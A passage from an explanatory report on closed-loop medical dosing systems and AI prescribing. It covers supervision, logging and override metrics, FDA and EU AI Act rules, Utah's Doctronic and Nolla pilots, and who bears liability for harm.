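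Each patient on a closed-loop system needs a named supervisor, and a new one whenever that person takes a break. Someone in a remote monitoring room can help notice a problem, but the hospital shouldn't rely on them to fix it. If nobody nearby is free to supervise, the system should stop, even if it was working well.

### Logs and monitoring

After an incident, a log should let a reviewer reconstruct the reading, the dose the controller ordered, the dose the pump delivered and what people did. All the devices' clocks need to be synchronized. If the pump's clock runs five minutes fast and the pump cuts the norepinephrine at 14:00, the log will show the cut at 14:05. If blood pressure then starts to fall at 14:03, the fall will seem to have come first, and the reviewer may look for bleeding when the cut in norepinephrine was the cause.

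Felippe and colleagues want studies to report the share of readings that the software rejected, the amount of missing signal and the delay from measurement to command. A hospital can track the same figures for each ward. The average amount of missing signal isn't enough, because it doesn't show how long each gap lasts. A loss of 1% comes to about 14 minutes a day, which is harmless if spread over many ten-second gaps but could be fatal as a single gap.

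Comparing sensor readings with a second measurement reveals drift. If the catheters on one ward read on average 1 mmHg above the arm cuff in January and 6 mmHg above it in June, the cause could be a batch of transducers or a change in how staff set their height. Any one patient's readings would vary too much to reveal the shift.

Changes in the controller's performance are harder to interpret, because a successful treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues describe the general case, in which an AI system correctly identifies patients at high risk and their carers then prevent the harm. In a closed loop this happens repeatedly. If a controller predicts a fall in pressure and prevents it, the log contains a prediction that didn't come true. A fair check compares the measured pressure with the pressure the controller expected after the dose it gave.

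Monitoring should include the slowest response times as well as the median. The median can stay at one minute for a year while the slowest tenth of responses goes from three minutes to eight, and the patients at risk are the ones waiting for those responses.

Override counts are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose a hospital records 60 overrides per 1,000 hours in the first three months and 20 per 1,000 hours a year later. To find out why the rate fell, someone has to review a sample of the log, including hours in which nobody intervened, and judge, without knowing what the staff did, when an override was needed. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes of such a review.

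| Per 1,000 hours | First three months | A year later: better system | A year later: less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Times when an override was needed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Needed overrides that staff made | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Median response to an alarm | 60 seconds | 55 seconds | 150 seconds |

The override rate is the same in the last two columns, but in one, staff have stopped interfering with a loop that has improved, while in the other, they miss six of the ten problems that require intervention.

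Overrides may also fall because staff no longer switch the loop on for difficult patients, or because they have learned to inject a drug by hand instead of overriding. The reasons staff record for overrides help explain the fall, if the device offers a short list and lets them wait until the patient is safe to fill it in.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of its disagreements with human reviewers were human errors. A second reviewer should therefore check disputed cases. Where a hospital can't afford much review, unannounced drills are a cheaper check. If staff override the system less often but also take over more slowly in drills, reduced attention is the more likely explanation for the fall in overrides, and the extra supervisor should return until takeover times recover.

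## Approval, law and responsibility

After testing a closed-loop system and training its users, a manufacturer still needs permission to sell it. In the United States, the FDA grants this permission if the product is a medical device. Some software that advises doctors is not legally a device, but much of it is, so the legal distinction doesn't match the one between decision support and closed loops.

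### When advice escapes device regulation

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain medical software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document revised in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet four criteria to qualify for it. The table applies these criteria to a program that warns a doctor when a drug order conflicts with the patient's recorded allergies, and to a closed-loop system for norepinephrine.

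| Criterion | Allergy warning | Norepinephrine loop |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor system | Meets it, because it reads only the order and the allergy list | Fails, because it analyses the arterial pressure signal |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Meets it | Goes further, because it runs a pump |
| Supports a health professional or gives her recommendations | Meets it | Fails, because it gives the dose itself |
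| Lets the professional review the basis of the recommendation, so that she needn't rely mainly on the software | Meets it if it names the drug and the allergy | Fails, because the dose arrives before anyone can review it |

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first criterion, which alone disqualifies almost any closed loop from the exclusion, because a loop can't work without a sensor. The exclusion also covers only software, so it never applied to the pump.

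Adding a confirmation button doesn't exempt a manufacturer from device regulation. Even if Rinehart's laptop only displayed a suggested infusion rate, it would still be a device because it would analyse the arterial signal.

Time pressure can also keep advice under regulation, though lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 revision changed this. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that FDA removed its discussion of time pressure and automation bias from that criterion, and concludes that more software can now avoid regulation. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA added time pressure to the fourth criterion, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. The National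 Law Review also found that one passage on the third criterion still states the old position.

Covington's reading is more convincing on time pressure. Software has to meet all four criteria, so failing a different one makes no difference. FDA still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. Treating a collapsing blood pressure surely is time-critical, but giving an insulin dose due in an hour may or may not be.

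The exclusion applies only to software for health professionals. An app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes doesn't qualify, however clearly it explains its advice.

### The FDA's closed-loop guidance

FDA took eight years to produce its guidance on closed loops. It held a workshop on critical-care systems in 2015, published a draft in December 2021 and issued the final text in September 2023. Manufacturers influenced the final text. In *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, Al-Faruque (2023) reports that FDA added devices that warm or cool patients after a request from Becton Dickinson, and added sensor drift after a request from GE.

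The guidance also covers closed loops for anaesthesia, ventilation, blood pressure, fluids and insulin. It applies whichever route the manufacturer takes to market. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A De Novo request is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the highest-risk devices. The guidance doesn't specify which route a particular loop needs or address whether a loop is a suitable way to deliver a particular drug. A well-designed norepinephrine controller can therefore still face questions about whether norepinephrine should be delivered by a closed loop.

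None of the recommendations is binding. FDA explains that "should" means "recommended", and that a manufacturer can use any other approach that satisfies the law. Manufacturers must, however, follow the quality-system regulation, which has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. A manufacturer that ignores the guidance still has to control its design process and persuade FDA's reviewers that its own tests are good enough.

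For engineering, FDA relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers. FDA recommends that manufacturers follow this standard or an equivalent method, along with ISO 14971 on risk management. It also takes its definition of fallback mode and the idea of treating the patient as one element of the loop from IEC 60601-1-10. An engineer therefore has to describe how patients respond to norepinephrine much as she would describe how the pump responds to a command.

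IEC 60601-1-10 governs how a manufacturer analyses, designs and tests a controller. It doesn't require a particular time in range for a blood-pressure loop, so two controllers can both meet the standard and perform quite differently. A buyer who sees the standard on a specification sheet still needs to ask for the performance results.

When a manufacturer builds a closed-loop system from parts already on sale, FDA also wants it to check those parts' recalls and incident reports and to consider what the same faults would do in a closed loop.

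### What applies to a learned controller

FDA deliberately left specific recommendations on machine learning out of its guidance. Instead, it asks manufacturers to use its Q-Submission process to discuss the design and test plan of any controller built with machine learning. In this process, a company sends written questions before it applies and can request a meeting.

Early consultation can reveal a bad test plan before anyone spends two years carrying it out. But the advice goes to one company about one device, so hospitals and competitors get no public standard for judging a neural network that sets norepinephrine doses.

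A predetermined change control plan covers changes made to a device after approval. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but a provision that Congress added in December 2022 allows FDA to approve a plan for specified changes in advance. FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

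For a norepinephrine controller, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the network once a year on records from new patients. The protocol could require the new version to control blood pressure at least as safely as the old one in a fixed set of virtual patients, and to leave the dose cap unchanged. Replacing a PID controller with a neural network would be far outside such a plan. A controller that keeps learning at the bedside is also hard to fit into one, because it uses each new dosing rule on a patient before anyone has tested it.

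Automated insulin dosing has more specific rules. When FDA authorised Control-IQ in 2019, it created a legal category for interoperable automated glycaemic controllers, meaning dosing software designed to work with compatible sensors and pumps. Devices in this category must meet binding requirements called "special controls". The manufacturer must have clinical data representative of the intended users and show that treatment stays safe when the sensor or pump loses its connection and when it reconnects. The controller must record critical events. The companies that make the connected parts must also have a plan for who handles complaints and reports injuries.

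Without that last requirement, if one company's sensor sent a wrong reading to another company's software and a third company's pump delivered an overdose, each company could refer the injured person to the other two. The controls apply only to insulin, so the manufacturer of a closed-loop norepinephrine system can adopt similar controls but can't use the same regulatory category.

### Article 14 and European device law

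Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

| What the overseer must be able to do | For an anaesthetist with a norepinephrine loop |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Know that a rising rate at a steady pressure can mean bleeding |
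| Stay aware of automation bias | Check a doubtful reading with an arm cuff |
| Interpret the output correctly | See the mode, target and current rate |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Set the rate by hand |
| Stop the system in a safe state | End automatic control while the pump keeps running |

The wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act fits advice better than automatic treatment, because nobody can disregard a dose the patient has already received. The article also sets no limit on how long an override may take to work, and doesn't explicitly require it to stay in effect. A pump that returned to the rejected dose after two minutes would arguably fail the general requirement of effective oversight, but an explicit rule would be better.

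A medical closed loop also has to satisfy device law. Rule 22 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which mentions closed-loop systems by name, covers therapeutic devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the patient's treatment. It puts them in class III, the highest, and an independent body has to assess them before sale. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs this kind of assessment. A manufacturer can document compliance with both laws in one procedure.

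A conventional controller may not fall under Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a PID formula written by engineers probably doesn't do that. The anaesthetist needs the same stop button with either kind of controller, so a hospital shouldn't accept a worse override on a conventional pump even if the Act doesn't cover it.

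Hospitals have their own duties under the Act. Article 26 requires "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system, to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

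The people assigned to supervise need competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". These requirements cover most of the conditions for effective supervision described earlier, except time. A court might decide that "support" includes enough staff, but this isn't explicit in the text.

The EU has postponed the August 2026 deadline that Dennstädt and colleagues give for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety law, so it applies to closed-loop systems.

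A European Commission proposal from December 2025 could matter more than the delay. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would not apply to them directly. The Commission could then introduce similar requirements through device law. Until lawmakers settle this, manufacturers would be sensible to design for Article 14, because a good closed-loop system needs nearly everything the article requires.

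### Utah's prescription pilot

The prescribing agent discussed at the start has a real counterpart in Utah, where a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions. It tests whether software will be legally allowed to make a treatment decision without a clinician, though it isn't a closed loop.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions, runs for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). A patient confirms her identity online and answers questions about her medicines and health, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends a renewal to a pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. The charge is $4 (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*).

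The software can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human review.

Oversight of prescription renewals decreases in three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a clinician reviews renewals soon after the software issues them. In the third, clinicians check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. That would reduce oversight much more, because a harmful renewal would have a 90% chance of not being reviewed.

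Accounts of the first phase differ too. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a comment in JAMA Health Forum, describes a review of the first 250 patients, while Becker's describes a review of 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Even if none of 250 renewals were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 12 in every 1,000. Checking 250 prescriptions in each class would give much better evidence.

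### What the early results show

Doctronic's data from the first five months look good on the surface. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would approve about 655 of these and question 65. The second would agree with the AI on about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither physician would be ready to approve.

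The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because a second physician reviewed only the disagreements. That physician could change a "no" to a "yes" but could not question any of the 655 approvals. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the approvals to a second physician. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The AI and a physician can also agree because both lack the same fact. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asks someone on a blood thinner about black stools, a possible sign of bleeding, the reviewer may not learn of them either. Access to the patient's existing medical record would help. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making such access a condition of the pilot. State of Utah's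 *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, lists improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor instead of renewing, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily, but physicians would not have reviewed the changed system, so the company should repeat at least part of the first phase.

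The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

In another Utah pilot, the company Legion needs more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both be too low, although the two companies may measure agreement differently.

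### Critics, the FDA and new laws

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the program to be suspended immediately. The members had learned of it only after it went live. They objected on medical grounds that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the drug being renewed. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months.

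The state refused the next day, saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the medical objection. That objection mainly concerns the later phases, when physicians won't see most renewals before the patient takes the drug.

Doctronic's best argument is that the present system harms patients too. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to people not taking their medicines, and says difficulty getting them accounts for about 30% of the problem. Those are the company's figures, and a chatbot can't remove every obstacle, since some patients can't afford the drug. But someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and can't get an appointment would be better off with a correct automatic renewal than with none.

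Whether the software also needs the FDA's permission is unsettled. Doctronic's executives regard the software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Inquirer whether they had approached the FDA. The FDA told the newspaper that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Becker's reports that the agency called the program outside its purview. Doctronic's position looks weak under the text of the law once the software works alone. The exclusion for decision support requires a health professional who receives a recommendation and can review its basis, and in the third phase nobody would do either for most renewals. However, this has little effect while the FDA chooses not to enforce the law.

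The Inquirer reports that other states, including Iowa and Idaho, also have bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Requiring both would at least stop each regulator from leaving the question to the other.

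In Utah, AI now writes some first-time prescriptions as well as renewals. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's app began prescribing eight acne creams and gels on 5 October. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the app sends them, and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. Nolla met the licensing board before it started, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because their likely side effects are redness and peeling, but good results with them would be little evidence that an app could safely prescribe blood thinners.

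### Who may have to answer for harm

Several people or organisations can share liability for one injury. The details depend on the country and the contract, but claims usually rest on the following grounds.

| Who | Usual ground for a claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Defective design, manufacture or warnings | The controller winds up behind a closed tap and then gives an overdose |
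| Hospital | Careless buying, staffing, training or maintenance | One nurse covers four norepinephrine loops |
| Clinician | Care below the standard of a reasonable colleague | An anaesthetist beside the pump ignores a low-pressure alarm |
| Patient who runs the device | Carelessness that may reduce her compensation | She reads a recall notice and keeps using the sensor |

In the US, a device's route to market can decide whether an injured person has a claim against the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of a device with premarket approval, unless the manufacturer broke the federal rules. Manufacturers of devices cleared through the 510(k) process generally don't have this protection. Two people hurt by the same kind of dosing error could therefore have very different chances in court if one pump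 had premarket approval and the other had 510(k) clearance.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to claim compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. A court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one, which could help someone injured by a neural network that even its developers can't fully explain.

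Utah's arrangement leaves most of the risk with the company. The state accepts no responsibility for losses, and a participant that breaks the law or its agreement can face all the usual civil and criminal penalties, according to FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*. The National Law Review calls such agreements "not quite a safe harbor from all liability". Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to a physician's standard, which makes it more likely that an injured patient will be compensated.

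The pharmacist's position is less clear. US pharmacists share responsibility for the prescriptions they fill. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, Quarles asks how this responsibility applies when software made the decision, and whether the pharmacy will be able to tell that it did.

### Should the supervisor take the blame?

In the earlier example, a network fault stopped four norepinephrine loops, and the nurse could reach only two patients in time. Suppose a third patient is harmed. The hospital's records list the nurse as the supervisor, and the log records her arrival after the patient's blood pressure had collapsed.

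Blaming her would be unfair, because nobody in her position could have prevented the harm. The hospital could have calculated this in advance from the distance between beds and the time the drug takes to work. The manufacturer could have provided a fallback that kept the patients safe for longer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for cases like this, where the human operator absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

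If the blame falls on whichever nurse is named on a form, the hospital has less reason to hire a second nurse, because hiring is expensive and writing a name on a form costs nothing.

Others argue that someone at the bedside must be clearly responsible. A nurse who knows that the manufacturer or hospital will answer for every failure may watch less closely, and complacency is already a problem. Professionals also have a duty to speak up when an assignment is unsafe, so a nurse who accepts four loops without objecting bears some responsibility for what follows. A nurse can also easily claim afterwards that there was no time. Manufacturers add that if they had to pay for every supervision failure, they might withdraw loops that do more good than harm.

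These are good reasons to hold supervisors responsible for what they could have done, but not for the impossible. The claim about time is easier to check with a closed loop than with most medical work, because the log records when the alarm sounded and when somebody acted. If a nurse had four minutes, needed two and spent six on a private phone call, she should answer for it. If a competent colleague in her place would also have arrived too late, whoever decided on the staffing or the fallback is responsible. The duty to object is real, but a nurse on a short-staffed night shift may have nobody to hand the patients to.

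An injured patient shouldn't have to wait for compensation while the manufacturer and the hospital argue about what the system's log shows and who is to blame. One of them could pay first and recover a share from the other later. The hospital can settle much of this arrangement in the purchase contract, which should also guarantee it access to the complete log.

Utah's acne pilot raises the same problem, although it doesn't involve a pump. According to HealthDay, each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. Once the monthly checks begin, a physician may see only one prescription in ten, on average about two weeks after the app sent it. If one of the other nine harms a patient, the clinician named on it may never have seen it, in which case they could not have prevented the harm.
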